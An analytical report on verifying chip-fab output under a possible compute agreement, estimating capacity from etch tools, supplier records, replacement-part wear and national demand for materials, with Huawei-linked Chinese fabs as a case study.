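Suppose each of the reference fab's wafers needs 100 plasma etches. Suppose also that an etch tool has four chambers, each chamber takes four minutes per wafer, and the tool runs 80% of the time. Real values vary widely between processes. One tool then handles 60 wafers an hour for 584 hours a month, or about 35,000 passes. The fab needs a million passes a month, so it needs 29 etch tools.

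If the plant had no EUV and exposed each of the 15 finest layers three times, it would need at least two more etches per layer. Quadrupling the lines with ALD coatings would add about six etches per layer.

| Reference fab | Etches per wafer | Etch tools needed |
|---|---|---|
| With EUV | 100 | 29 |
| Without EUV, three exposures per fine layer | 130 | 38 |
| Without EUV, quadrupled lines in every fine layer | 190 | 55 |

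At $5–10 million each, even the 26 extra machines in the last row would together cost less than the most expensive EUV machine. The plant would also need more ALD tools. Coating each of the 15 layers once with 20 nm of film, at three seconds per cycle, would take ten minutes per layer and occupy 43 chambers, or 11 four-chamber tools. Quadrupling the lines takes two coatings per layer, which would double the number of tools. Machines that coat many wafers at once could reduce it.

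Inspectors who want a true upper limit on output have to assume that a cheat gets as many wafers as possible from its tools. If they assume that the 29 tools never stop and have six chambers each, the limit rises from about 10,000 wafers a month to 19,000. They also have to assume that the process uses as few etches as possible.

Counting several kinds of tool gives a tighter limit on output, because a plant can't produce more than its scarcest type allows. *Learning to Optimize Capacity Planning in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) uses SMT2020, a computer model of a large fab with 1,314 machines, in which each product takes 242 to 583 steps. According to *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (2025), the model has 105 groups of machines and treats those in a group as interchangeable. In a real fab, some machines can't run every operation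 assigned to their group, so output would be lower than a simple count suggests.

The tool count is least informative for small plants. By the formula, a plant that starts 1,000 wafers a month needs only three etch tools. In practice, it needs different tools for silicon, insulators and metals. If it had one machine from each of the model's groups, it would have 105 machines, which would be idle much of the time. Inspectors would easily notice the machines but would overestimate the plant's output from their number.

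### Who makes the tools and their parts

Five companies make 80–85% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They are ASML; KLA, which makes inspection and measuring tools; and Lam Research, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron (TEL), which compete in etching and deposition.

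ASM International, a Dutch company separate from the big five toolmakers, is a leading maker of atomic layer deposition (ALD) tools. McGuire (2025) therefore overstated the big five's share when he told Congress, in *Protecting the Foundation*, that they make all advanced etch and deposition tools. Inspectors who collected records only from the big five would miss ASM's records.

The toolmakers in turn buy much of what goes into their machines. The committee found that they often get half or more of their components from other companies. An etch chamber needs these main subsystems:

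- Vacuum pumps and valves keep the pressure low and steady.
- Radio-frequency generators supply the alternating voltage, and matching networks stop the plasma from reflecting the power back.
- Flow controllers measure out the gases.
- An electrostatic chuck holds the wafer flat with electric charge and helps to control its temperature.

SEMI's *European Suppliers Dominate Vacuum Subsystems Market* (2021) calls pumps, gauges and valves toolmakers' largest parts expense. Yole Group's *Critical subsystems suppliers are the superstars of the semiconductor supply chain* lists Advanced Energy, COMET and MKS among the suppliers of generators and other power equipment. The table combines the committee's and SEMI's figures with a cryogenic etch entry from *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) and a less reliable valve figure from The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor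 Equipment*, an unsigned web page.

| Product | Main suppliers | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML | About 83% |
| Cryogenic etch tools, for flash memory | Lam, TEL | All |
| Vacuum subsystems (2020) | Edwards, Pfeiffer, VAT | 55% |
| Vacuum valves for chipmaking | VAT | 75% |

Export controls often cover the finished tool more tightly than these parts. The US control text in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A ECCN categories* defines some deposition tools by what they can do, such as filling a gap with tungsten without leaving a void wider than 3 nm. A pump or generator shipped separately doesn't meet that definition. US rules also cover parts specially designed for controlled tools and block sales of components to most large Chinese toolmakers. But McGuire says allied countries restrict only the specially designed parts, and that Japan is one of the two largest suppliers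 of subsystems. Ball (2025) warned in *Export Control Loopholes* that Chinese companies can use uncontrolled components to rebuild advanced tools themselves.

A proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would have agencies assess whether electrostatic chucks, matching networks and certain generators are chokepoints.

An agreement that recorded only sales of finished tools would have the same gap. A state could import subsystems, assemble etch tools at home and never appear in a foreign toolmaker's order book. Inspectors could compare a domestic toolmaker's purchases with its declared output:

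chambers built ≈ generators bought ÷ generators per chamber

If each chamber has two generators, one to sustain the plasma and one to accelerate the ions, the reference fab's 29 etch tools contain 232 generators. A toolmaker would have to account for buying 232 more generators than it needed for its declared sales and spare parts. Pumps would be less useful for this check, because laboratories and solar-cell factories buy them too.

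### The plants linked to Huawei

A group of Chinese chip plants offers a partial test of these methods. Huawei, which designs the Ascend chips, has been under US trade restrictions since 2019. In 2023, Bloomberg reported a warning from the Semiconductor Industry Association that Huawei was acquiring and building fabs under other companies' names. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* names five companies, including the memory maker SwaySure and the chipmakers SiEn, PXW and PST. *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* notes that Huawei has rejected reports that it runs such a network.

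These plants operated more openly than an undeclared fab would. The companies were registered and bought tools under their own names. If the reports are right, they concealed who directed the plants and what the plants were for.

Stokols (2026) found in *China's Chip cities* that the Chinese corporate registry lists the toolmaker SiCarrier as wholly owned by an investment company belonging to the city of Shenzhen. The US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" as one of SiCarrier's aliases. The House committee traced SwaySure, PST and PXW to the same city-owned investor. These findings connect the companies to one another, but the claim that Huawei directs them relies on other evidence, much of it from unnamed people in the industry.

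Satellite images of three plants in the Guanlan district of Shenzhen showed their construction more clearly than who controlled them. The Financial Times published the images in 2025. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the complex had been under construction since 2022. The Financial Times also used site visits and interviews, and identified one plant as Huawei's own, but sources cited by DIGITIMES said that it was probably SwaySure's.

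Tool orders gave the best idea of scale. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that the network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, after buying almost none in 2022. That spending would make the network the fourth-largest buyer in the world and could equip roughly one new fab. The House committee later found that SwaySure, PST and SiEn were each among the 30 largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024.

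The United States did not add those three companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, until December 2024. SwaySure had registered 33 months earlier. The toolmakers knew much sooner what they were selling and to whom, but each saw only its own sales. The committee published its analysis of their combined records ten months after the listing. It did not accuse any toolmaker of breaking the law.

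Tracking only listed buyers would have given a false picture of Lam's sales to China. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to Chinese companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to companies that the US restricted later rose by about $2 billion. The committee suggests that the new buyers may have been substitutes for the old ones. An agreement that tracked a country's total purchases would still count tools bought under a different company's name.

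But it is hard to tell what a country is making from its total purchases. McGuire puts China's purchases of ASML's DUV immersion machines at 90 in 2024, up from 15–20 a year in 2021 and 2022. If each machine exposes 150 wafers an hour for 584 hours a month, and a 7 nm process without EUV needs 60 immersion exposures per wafer, the 90 machines could support about 131,000 wafers a month, equal to the output of 13 reference fabs. The Next Web reports that Huawei is aiming for 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026. At the reference fab's die size and yield, this would take about 4,200 wafers a month, or 3% of what the 90 machines could support.

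Fabs also use the machines for 28 nm products, so most of their capacity probably goes to other chips, which makes a small diversion easy to hide. According to the committee, Chinese orders for one older immersion model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, purportedly for ordinary fabs, although the same machine can make 7 nm chips.

Tool counts could also help inspectors check rumours. In July 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) described plans for a memory plant involving Huawei and SwaySure. *China's Memory Manufacturing Push* gives its planned capacity as 140,000 wafer starts a month. Nobody has independently confirmed the plans, and Slashdot's *Is Huawei Building Its Own DRAM Fab?* notes that many of the technical details come from a single social media account. At 100 etches per wafer, such a plant would need about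 400 etch tools. If the toolmakers had no orders on that scale, the plant would have to be much smaller, still far from completion or equipped by Chinese toolmakers. Chinese equipment is a possibility, because DIGITIMES reports that one SwaySure fab may use only SiCarrier's tools. Inspectors would then have to look for SiCarrier's purchases of subsystems.

### Two buildings, one fab

Patel and colleagues describe two SMIC buildings joined by a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track that carries wafers between them. One building makes advanced chips and is on the Entity List. The other officially runs only older processes and can import many tools that the first can't. They argue that the two are effectively a single fab. They infer from the layout that SMIC shares tools between the buildings, but they do not document any wafer moving from one to the other.

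Even without such proof, the track matters for an agreement. Suppose the advanced building has ten etch tools and the other has 30. If each wafer needs 100 etches, inspectors who looked only at the advanced building would estimate its capacity at about 3,500 wafers a month. If its wafers could use all 40 tools, and there were enough tools of other kinds, the limit would be about 14,000. The agreement should therefore count all buildings that wafers can reach as one fab and require states to declare the tracks between them.

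Companies can also move tools and wafers without leaving a record. Patel and colleagues report that Pengjin High-Tech, which was not on the Entity List, was building a clean room across the street from PXW, a listed company. They add that a company can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab. Inspectors could record each tool's serial number on delivery and later check that the tool was still at its declared location.

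### Installation engineers and used tools

An etch tool must be connected to power, gas lines, pumps and exhaust treatment, then carefully adjusted, before it can process saleable wafers. The toolmaker's engineers usually do much of this work, so they know the tool's address and how many chambers it has. On later visits they can also see how heavily it has been used, partly from the wear on its parts.

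Service records might have drawn attention to the Chinese plants before the US listed them. According to the House committee, ASML applied in 2023 and 2024 for US licences to send items to SwaySure, SiEn and its own repair subsidiaries in China. None of the applications the committee reviewed had been approved. McGuire says that allied companies still keep staff at advanced Chinese fabs, including SMIC's and Huawei's, and that China probably couldn't keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help.

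American engineers can no longer work at these fabs. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes a bill that would press the Netherlands and Japan to impose similar limits on servicing. A House committee advanced the bill in April 2026, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). A service ban might gradually reduce a fab's capacity, but it would also remove the outsiders most likely to notice an undeclared line. An arms control agreement could instead allow servicing on condition that the engineers reported every tool's serial number and location.

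Used tools are harder to track. A fab that upgrades may sell its old machines to a broker, and the original maker may never learn where they went. Many steps in an advanced process don't need the newest equipment, so a hidden plant could buy some of its tools this way. It would still need people to install and adjust the machines, perhaps former employees of the toolmakers, and recruiting them could leave a trace.

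The cheating state could also take used tools from its own declared fabs and record them as scrapped. As with rejected wafers, the agreement could require operators to keep discarded tools, and to dismantle them only while inspectors watch. The inspectors would need to check the chambers and generators, which are the parts most useful to a hidden plant, as well as the frame.

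## Replacement parts as a measure of how hard tools run

Plasma slowly erodes the chamber that holds it, so a fab must keep replacing parts as long as it runs. The number of tools in a fab limits how much it could produce, and the number of parts it wears out gives a rough estimate of how much it actually produces. The estimate is rough because the same kind of part can last ten times as long in one fab as in another.

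### What wears out and why

Wear in an etch chamber depends mainly on how long the plasma is on. Engineers measure this in RF hours, the hours that the radio-frequency generator powers the plasma. Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning* explains that fabs usually schedule cleaning by RF hours, although they can also count wafers.

**Focus rings** surround the wafer and are made of silicon, quartz or silicon carbide. Without one, the electric field bends at the wafer's edge and ions strike at a slant, as *Effects of the focus ring on uniformity in capacitively coupled plasma etching* describes. The plasma etches the ring along with the wafer, and a worn ring makes the etch uneven. Micron's patent application *Focus Ring Replacement Method for a Plasma Reactor* (Koltonski, 2015) gives the usual replacement interval as 700–1,000 RF hours.

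**Showerheads** are plates with many small holes that spread gas over the wafer. In many etch chambers, the showerhead is also the upper electrode. The plasma gradually widens the holes, which changes the gas flow. For one Tokyo Electron model, the conventional life was 500 RF hours, but engineers ran the part for 1,200 hours without harming the etch.

**Liners** protect the chamber walls from corrosive gases. *Controlling Etch Rate Drift And Particles During Plasma Processing* (Zhao, 2015), a Tokyo Electron patent application, reports that yttrium-based coatings can last more than 1,000 RF hours, while anodised aluminium may last only a couple of hundred.

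Electrostatic chucks fail when plasma gets in at the edge, erodes the epoxy seal and reaches the layers that produce the holding force. Greene Tweed's *Best Practices for Protecting & Extending the Life of Electrostatic Chucks* (2024) describes a customer that replaced its chucks after about 4,500 RF hours. With an extra seal, the chucks lasted up to 45,000 hours. Losing a chuck typically costs a fab $25,000–80,000, plus downtime.

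**Seals** keep air out of the vacuum. DuPont's *Extending Lifetime of Critical Seals in HDPCVD Processes* reports that cleaning plasma cracked the seals in one valve on deposition tools at imec, and engineers replaced them every 5,000 wafers. Seals made of a newer material lasted for 10,000 wafers.

**Polishing pads** wear down as wafers and slurry rub against them and as a conditioner, a diamond-studded disc, scrapes them to keep them rough. Brannon, an engineer at Texas Instruments, tested a pad that degraded after about 400 wafers. Conditioners last longer. 3M (2014) gave a baseline life of about 1,000 wafers for one process and set a target of 7,000.

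**Sputtering targets** are metal discs that wear away as ions knock atoms off them to form thin films on wafers. Praxair's *AdvanTage™ tantalum targets* measures target life by the electrical energy the tool delivers. A standard copper target for 300 mm wafers lasts 1,300 kWh, and Praxair's own lasts 2,100 kWh. An aluminium target for 200 mm wafers lasts 1,600 kWh, enough for 9,500 films one micrometre thick. It would presumably last for about 95,000 films a tenth as thick, so inspectors would need to know the film thickness to estimate wafer output from target use.

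Several of these figures come from companies selling longer-lasting parts, which have a reason to quote a short life for the alternatives.

### From rings to wafers

The basic estimate is:

wafers processed ≈ parts replaced × wafers per part

For a part rated in RF hours, the number of wafers per part is its life divided by the plasma time each wafer needs.

One of the reference fab's etch chambers takes four minutes per wafer and runs 584 hours a month. If the plasma is on for three of those four minutes, and the chamber spends the rest moving the wafer and adjusting the gas, each etch takes 0.05 RF hours. A focus ring then lasts for 14,000–20,000 etches, so the chamber needs a new one every seven to ten weeks.

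If inspectors learn that a chamber went through six rings in a year, and each ring lasts 14,000–20,000 etches, they can estimate that the chamber performed 84,000–120,000 etches. But they don't know how worn the ring was at the start and end of the year, so six replacements could represent anything from five to seven ring lifetimes, which widens the range to 70,000–140,000. The error from ring wear mostly averages out across a large fab. An error in the assumed ring life does not, because it affects every chamber in the same direction.

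The whole reference fab performs a million etches a month, which takes 50,000 RF hours, or 600,000 a year. If each chamber has one of each part, its yearly use is:

| Part | Life in RF hours | Replacements per year |
|---|---|---|
| Focus ring | 700–1,000 | 600–860 |
| Showerhead | 500–1,200 | 500–1,200 |
| Liner with yttrium-based coating | More than 1,000 | Fewer than 600 |
| Liner of anodised aluminium | About 200 | About 3,000 |
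| Electrostatic chuck | 4,500–45,000 | 13–130 |

Chucks are therefore a poor measure of output unless inspectors know which seals the fab uses. If they saw 130 replacements and assumed the longer life, they would conclude that the plant was ten times its real size.

The errors multiply even with focus rings. Suppose inspectors find that a hidden plant receives 60 rings a month. The table shows how the range of their estimate widens the less they know about the process.

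| What inspectors know about the process | Estimated wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes of plasma per etch and 100 etches per wafer | 8,400–12,000 |
| 2–3.5 minutes of plasma per etch and 100 etches per wafer | 7,200–18,000 |
| 2–3.5 minutes of plasma per etch and 100–190 etches per wafer | 3,800–18,000 |

The last row allows for a plant that uses many extra etches to avoid EUV. The range is nearly fivefold, which is narrow enough to tell a large plant from a very small one but much too wide to check compliance with a production cap.

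At a declared fab, inspectors could use the tools' own data to narrow the range. *Mid-Ring Erosion Compensation in Substrate Processing Systems* describes a controller that uses a worn ring's hours of use and rate of wear to calculate how far to raise it, so a tool with such a controller has to track each ring's hours. In *Edge Ring or Process Kit for Semiconductor Process Module*, a sensor under the ring measures the wear and signals when to replace it. With such a sensor, replacement intervals would vary between chambers, but each discarded ring would have lost about the same amount of material.

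Changes in etching speed can also confirm that liners were replaced. Kang (2024), in *Plasma Etching Behavior of Y2O3 coatings by SF6 Plasma Pre-Treatment*, found at SK hynix that etching slowed after engineers replaced the liners, then gradually sped up as fluorine reacted with the new coating. The chamber adjusts its etch time to compensate. If a fab claimed to have fitted new liners but its logs showed no such change, inspectors could ask where the liners had gone. The test would be weaker if the fab first treated new liners with fluorine plasma, which Kang found makes the change smaller. This treatment can take up to 12 hours, so Kang suggests using a coating that already contains fluorine instead, which would probably weaken the test too.

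### Who holds the records

Toolmakers sell many of the replacement parts for their own machines, and this business is large and steady. Futurum Group's *Lam Research Q2 FY 2026 Highlights AI-Driven Demand and Packaging Gains* reports that Lam's customer support group had revenue of $7.2 billion in 2025. That is about a third of the company's total, which was more than $20 billion according to StatementDog's earnings call transcript, *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Support revenue was about $2.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025. AlphaStreet's *Lam Research Corporation LRCX Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* describes the quarter to March 2026 as the first to reach $2 billion.

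Lam has more than 100,000 chambers in use, so its support revenue comes to roughly $72,000 per chamber per year. The reference fab's 116 etch chambers would bring in about $8.4 million a year, or 0.12% of that revenue. This is too little to notice in the company's accounts, but it would show clearly in Lam's order records for one address.

Support revenue is also a poor guide to running hours, because it includes upgrades and some equipment sales as well as spare parts. AllMind AI's *Q1 2026 Lam Research Corp Earnings Call* reports that support revenue grew faster than the number of installed machines in the quarter to September 2025. Customers may have been running their tools harder, but they may also have bought more upgrades or paid higher prices.

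Independent makers sell compatible parts. CoorsTek's *Ceramic Components for Plasma Etch Equipment* lists focus rings, and Furuuchi Chemical's *Sputtering Targets* advertises coils and sets of parts for Applied Materials' sputtering tools. These companies know who bought a part and which model it fits, but may not know which machine it went into or whether that machine is declared. Inspectors who asked only the toolmakers would miss these sales. Export licences would not fill the gap, because a fab that is not itself under restrictions would often need no licence to buy the uncontrolled components that Ball describes.

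Many parts go back into use after cleaning and recoating. KoMiCo's *The Hidden Core Technology of the Semiconductor Industry* (2026) explains that chipmakers' own engineers used to clean parts, and that outside specialists took over as the work became harder. KoMiCo, a South Korean company, reports in a description of its cleaning process (2026) that it tracks each part's history and location, stores images of defects and issues a certificate with every cleaned part. It also analyses the contamination to choose a cleaning method. Inspectors could use that analysis to check whether a part came from the kind of process the fab had declared.

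Because fabs can refurbish used parts, their purchases of new parts are not a reliable measure of how many wafers they process. UCT's *Cleaning* advertises a method that allows up to ten times more cleans before a part needs recoating. A fab that adopted it could buy far fewer new parts without making fewer chips, so inspectors would have to count each return from cleaning as well as each new part. Some refurbishers also make copies of parts. semiXicon's *E Chuck ESC Refurbishing, recondition, modification and duplication* (2024) offers copies of chucks from Lam, Tokyo Electron, Applied Materials and Hitachi tools. A hidden fab could buy copies from such a refurbisher or clean its parts itself, and the toolmakers would have no record of either.

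### Orders above what declared tools need

At a declared fab, inspectors could compare parts with running hours:

unexplained RF hours ≈ parts used × RF hours per part − declared RF hours

Suppose a fab uses the same process as the reference fab, declares 100,000 wafers a month, and runs its etch chambers for a total of 500,000 RF hours a month. If its focus rings last 850 hours on average, according to its logs, it needs about 588 rings a month. A hidden line the size of the reference fab would need another 59, and one a tenth that size would need six. Inspectors who could predict the fab's needs to within 5%, or 29 rings, would notice the larger line but miss the smaller one.

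An excess of replacement parts could mean that the declared tools are running longer than the fab admits, or that the parts are going to undeclared tools. The hour counts in the declared tools' controllers can help distinguish the two. If the counts match the declaration, the declared tools have not run extra hours, unless someone has altered the logs.

Rings may also wear out faster for innocent reasons, such as a new recipe that uses more power or harsher gases. Semiconductor Digest's *Lam Research takes uniformity control to the edge* notes that chambers need more frequent wet cleaning as process margins get tighter, and parts may wear out sooner as a result. If a recipe is the cause, ring life should fall only in the chambers that run it. Inspectors could test this by measuring a few discarded rings.

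Fabs also replace parts early. Koltonski reports that restoring the vacuum and requalifying a chamber can take one to two days, so a technician who has opened it for another repair has good reason to change a half-worn ring as well. The maintenance log should then show both jobs on the same day, and the old ring should have visible material left. A cheat could discard good rings to support a false claim of early replacement, but each ring would cost money and still have to match the logs.

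Precautionary buying is common too. Brannon writes that a pad supplier warned fabs in early 2016 that it might run short, which would give any fab a reason to order ahead. New trade restrictions can have the same effect. In late 2025, Lam expected a US rule on affiliates of restricted companies to cost it about $200 million in one quarter, and customers who expected such a rule might well have bought spares early. Parts bought as a precaution should still be in the storeroom, where inspectors can count them.

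A fab hiding production could also keep its orders low by running parts past their normal life. The showerhead that lasted 1,200 hours instead of 500 shows that parts can be scheduled for replacement well before they need it. A fab that accepted more failed chips could run its parts even longer, so a normal level of orders does not rule out extra production.

### Orders for scrapped or idle tools

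Orders for a tool that a fab has declared scrapped or idle are easier to interpret. The tool should use no focus rings, so inspectors don't need to know the process or the exact life of a ring. Steady orders of one ring every seven to ten weeks would suggest that one chamber was running at the reference fab's rate.

This works best for tool models that are rare in the country. A focus ring has to fit its chamber, so a fab that says it has scrapped its only four tools of a certain model has little reason to keep buying rings for them. If it still has 100 others of the same model, a few extra rings will look like ordinary maintenance.

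A single order for replacement parts is weak evidence that a tool is running. The purchasing department may have forgotten to cancel the order, or the fab may be stocking up on spares before the part goes out of production. The fab may also have sold the tool and still be ordering parts for the new owner. It could show inspectors the unopened parts, or name the buyer so that they can visit the tool. If the fab says the tool is idle, inspectors could read its RF-hour counter on two visits to check whether it ran in between. If the fab says it is restarting the tool, one new set of parts would be plausible, but a second set a few months later would mean that the tool had been running.

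Refurbishers' records would be especially useful here because a worn part, unlike a newly purchased one, is evidence of use. If a cleaning company received a freshly contaminated liner from a tool that had supposedly stood idle for a year, precautionary buying could not explain the contamination.

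## Ordinary demand that could hide a diversion

Most purchases of chip inputs are easy to explain innocently, because makers of screens, solar panels, car chips and memory buy far more of them than a hidden fab would. Such purchases are therefore weaker evidence than a dirty liner from a supposedly idle tool, which is hard to explain. Ordinary demand hides a diversion best when the other buyers use the same grade in large quantities.

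China is the hardest case, since all these industries are large there. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, cites a SEMI forecast that mainland China will need 3 million 300 mm wafers a month in 2026. The reference fab's 10,000 would add 0.3%. For other inputs, the share also depends on how demanding the process is:

share added = (10,000 ÷ 3,000,000) × (use per wafer in the reference fab ÷ average use per wafer in the country)

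The reference fab has 60 DUV layers per wafer. If the average Chinese wafer has 30, the fab would add about 0.7% to national demand for DUV resist. The figure of 30 is a guess, but even if the average were 10, the fab would add only 2%.

### Displays and solar cells

Display makers build transistors on sheets of glass much as fabs build them on silicon. Display patterns are much coarser, so display makers can use resists similar to g-line and i-line chip resists. Ruihong (2026), a Chinese resist maker, sells display resist alongside g-line, i-line and KrF resists for chips. 彤程 (2026), known in English as Red Avenue, can make about 6,000 tonnes of display resist and 1,000 tonnes of chip resist a year. The reference fab would use about 9 tonnes of resist a year, less than 0.2% of Red Avenue's display resist capacity.

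A supplier could therefore try to ship chip resist under a display label. A chemical test would expose some of these shipments, because Red Avenue's display resist uses phenolic resin and its KrF resist uses a different polymer, polyhydroxystyrene. The test would work less well for i-line resist, which usually contains phenolic resin too. A display-resist factory also couldn't easily switch to making chip resist. *2024年年度报告摘要* (2025), the annual report summary of the Chinese materials maker Aisen (江苏艾森半导体材料股份有限公司), ranks resists for circuit boards, displays and chips in rising order of technical difficulty.

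Masks are much easier to tell apart, because a display mask can be more than a metre across, far larger than any chip mask.

Among the cleaning gases, nitrogen trifluoride is the one whose ordinary demand could best hide a diversion. Wu and Cui (2025), in *含氟电子特气发展现状与展望*, a review of fluorine gases, projected that Chinese demand would grow from 16,000 tonnes in 2021 to 37,000 tonnes in 2025. If all of it went to 300 mm wafers, each wafer would use about 1 kg. Displays and solar cells also use the gas, so the real average is lower, but 1 kg is a reasonable guess for a demanding process. At that rate, the reference fab would use 120 tonnes a year. China exported 552 tonnes in September 2025, according to Mysteel's *China nitrogen trifluoride capacity rises 32% YoY by Nov* (2025), so a week's exports could supply the fab for most of a year.

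Ordinary demand could similarly hide a diversion of other fluorinated gases. *Subpart I of Part 98*, the US rule on greenhouse gases from electronics factories, lists makers of liquid crystal displays, solar cells, LEDs and micro-mechanical devices as possible users, alongside chip fabs. Demand outside electronics could hide a diversion of helium even better. TechInsights' *Electronic Gases Market to Reach $6.81B in 2026* (2026) puts the chip industry's share of world helium use at about 21%. The reference fab, with 0.1% of the world's wafer area, would use roughly 0.02% of the world's helium.

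Solar cells overlap with chips mainly in their raw materials. The reference fab would use about 0.002% of the world's polysilicon, nearly all of which goes into solar cells. But a cheat would gain little by claiming that chip-grade polysilicon was for solar cells, because a solar manufacturer has no reason to pay for that purity. Finished solar wafers also look different from chip wafers, because they are thin, roughly square and unpolished.

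The same company may make both solar and chip wafers. The 2025 prospectus of the Chinese wafer maker ESWIN (西安奕斯伟材料科技股份有限公司), *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书*, describes its rival TCL Zhonghuan as mainly a solar-wafer producer that also makes chip wafers. TrendForce reports that TCL Zhonghuan plans a plant in Shenzhen for 700,000 chip wafers a month, including test wafers. Inspectors would have to separate the company's two businesses before they could learn anything from its sales.

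The chip-wafer and solar-wafer markets do not always rise and fall together. Hsiao (2026), in *China's silicon wafer makers report profit gains of varying quality*, describes several chip-wafer makers returning to profit in the first half of 2026 while two solar-wafer makers lost money in an unrelated downturn. A company would struggle to attribute a jump in its chip-wafer sales to solar demand.

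### Mature chips, memory and sensors

Mature chips, made with older processes of roughly 28 nm and above, provide the best cover because their makers buy the same wafers and resists as an AI chip plant, and many of the same tools. Yicai Global's *Chinese 12-inch Wafer King Eswin Rises on USD1.8 Billion Factory Plan* lists processors, flash memory, image sensors and display drivers among the uses of 300 mm wafers.

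Some materials also work across many generations of chips. *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the annual report summary of the materials maker Hengkun (厦门恒坤新材料科技股份有限公司), describes a carbon coating that suits advanced memory and processors from 45 nm down to 7 nm. An order for it would not show whether the buyer was making AI chips or much older products. TrendForce reports that Hengkun is adding about 500 tonnes a year of capacity for KrF and ArF resists. That is about 70 times what the reference fab would use in all DUV grades.

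Ordinary demand would hide a diversion of ArF immersion resist less well, because few chips above the 28 nm class need it. A version of the reference fab without EUV would use about 8% of the capacity of the immersion machines China bought in 2024. China owns other immersion machines too, so the fab's share of national demand for this resist would be lower, probably a few percent.

Memory makers dominate demand for some gases. Wu and Cui link the growth in tungsten hexafluoride use to flash memory makers' move from 32 layers to 64 and then 128. They projected Chinese demand of 4,500 tonnes in 2025, four times the 2021 figure. The reference fab's 0.5–8 tonnes would be at most 0.2% of that. Hexafluorobutadiene, an etch gas, has a much smaller market, about 900 tonnes worldwide in 2021. But it is used mainly to etch flash memory, so an unusual order would be weak evidence of AI processor production.

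Micro-mechanical sensors, such as the accelerometers in phones and airbags, need deep silicon etching. The tool alternates between cutting with sulphur hexafluoride and coating the walls with a fluorocarbon, and can cut hundreds of micrometres into the silicon. High-bandwidth memory needs similar etching to make holes for the wires that connect its stacked dies. Sulphur hexafluoride is a poor signature because electrical equipment uses most of it, but the tools could be a better one. According to SEMI's *200mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026), micro-mechanical devices rely on 200 mm fabs, so an order for a 300 mm deep-etch tool is more likely to come from a memory or packaging plant than from a sensor maker.

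The table compares the main inputs. "Same" means that an ordinary buyer could use the grade that the reference fab needs.

| Input | Displays | Solar cells | Mature chips | Memory | Micro-mechanical sensors | What the reference fab would add to Chinese demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 mm wafers | None: glass sheets | Different shape and purity | Same | Same size, mostly polished | Mostly 200 mm | 0.3% |
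| i-line resist | Similar wavelength | Little use | Same | Same | Same | Under 1% |
| KrF resist | Different wavelength | None | Same | Same, often thicker films | Little use | About 0.7% |
| ArF immersion resist | Different wavelength | None | Same, around 28 nm | Same | None | A few percent without EUV |
| EUV resist and mask blanks | None | None | None | Same, for advanced working memory | None | Nearly all |
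| Nitrogen trifluoride | Same gas, purity varies | Same gas, purity varies | Same | Same | Some use | 0.3% |
| Silane | Same gas, purity varies | Same gas, purity varies | Same | Same | Same | Under 1% |
| Tungsten hexafluoride | Little use | Little use | Same | Same, much more for flash | Little use | 0.01–0.2% |
| DUV masks | Much larger plates | None | Same plates | Same plates | Same plates, coarser patterns | About 0.01%, from a world survey |
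| Etch tools | Built for glass sheets | Different tools | Many the same | Many the same, plus deep etching | Deep etching, mostly 200 mm | 0.7–1.3% |

The range for etch tools assumes that an average Chinese wafer needs 50 etches, compared with 100 in the reference fab and up to 190 without EUV. The silane estimate allows for the plant using three times as much silane per wafer as an average fab.

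### Why a large mature industry gives the most cover

A new mature-node fab can be much larger than the reference fab. TrendForce's *China No.3 Foundry Nexchip Reportedly Files for Hong Kong Listing* (2026) describes a planned line for 55,000 wafers a month at 40 and 28 nm. The Next Web (2026) reports that another Nexchip fab is expanding to 100,000 wafers a month. If either plant overstated its wafer needs by a tenth, the excess could meet at least half of the reference fab's needs.

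Growth in ordinary demand would also help hide a diversion. TrendForce expects China's share of world mature-node capacity to rise from 22% in 2021 to 53% in 2030. SEMI's *300mm Fab Outlook Report* (2026) forecasts that world 300 mm capacity will grow by 7% in 2026. At that rate, China's monthly demand would rise by 210,000 wafers over a year, and the reference fab's demand would equal about 17 days of that growth. An inspector who compared this year's purchases with last year's would find larger increases at many legitimate fabs.

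A slump in demand could also help a fab hide a diversion. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, says that Chinese contract chipmakers showed in early 2026 that they could run at full capacity on mature chips. A fab running at full capacity would have to buy extra materials or make fewer chips if it diverted some of its supply. If its customers cut their orders, it could keep buying at the old rate and divert what it no longer needed.

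The same hidden plant would be much easier to notice in a smaller industry:

| Country's existing use of 300 mm wafers | Increase from the reference fab |
|---|---|
| 3 million a month, as in China | 0.3% |
| 55,000 a month, a single ordinary fab | 18% |
| None | No ordinary demand to hide in |

Tracking spending would not solve the problem. SEMI (2026) puts world spending on wafer-fabrication materials at $45.8 billion in 2025, or about $390 for each 300 mm wafer's worth of silicon. Even at three times that rate, the reference fab would spend about $140 million a year. China spent $15.6 billion on chip materials in 2025, including packaging materials, so the fab would add about 0.9% to that total.

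### Inputs with almost no innocent use

No fab in China is known to use EUV in volume production, so mature-node demand there could not explain a regular supply of EUV resist or EUV mask blanks. The high-purity tin compounds in dry EUV resist are similarly specific to EUV. Other precursors, the compounds that supply the atoms for a deposited film, vary more in how specific they are to advanced chips. Hafnium compounds, for example, are used in the transistors of advanced processors and also in some 28 nm chips.

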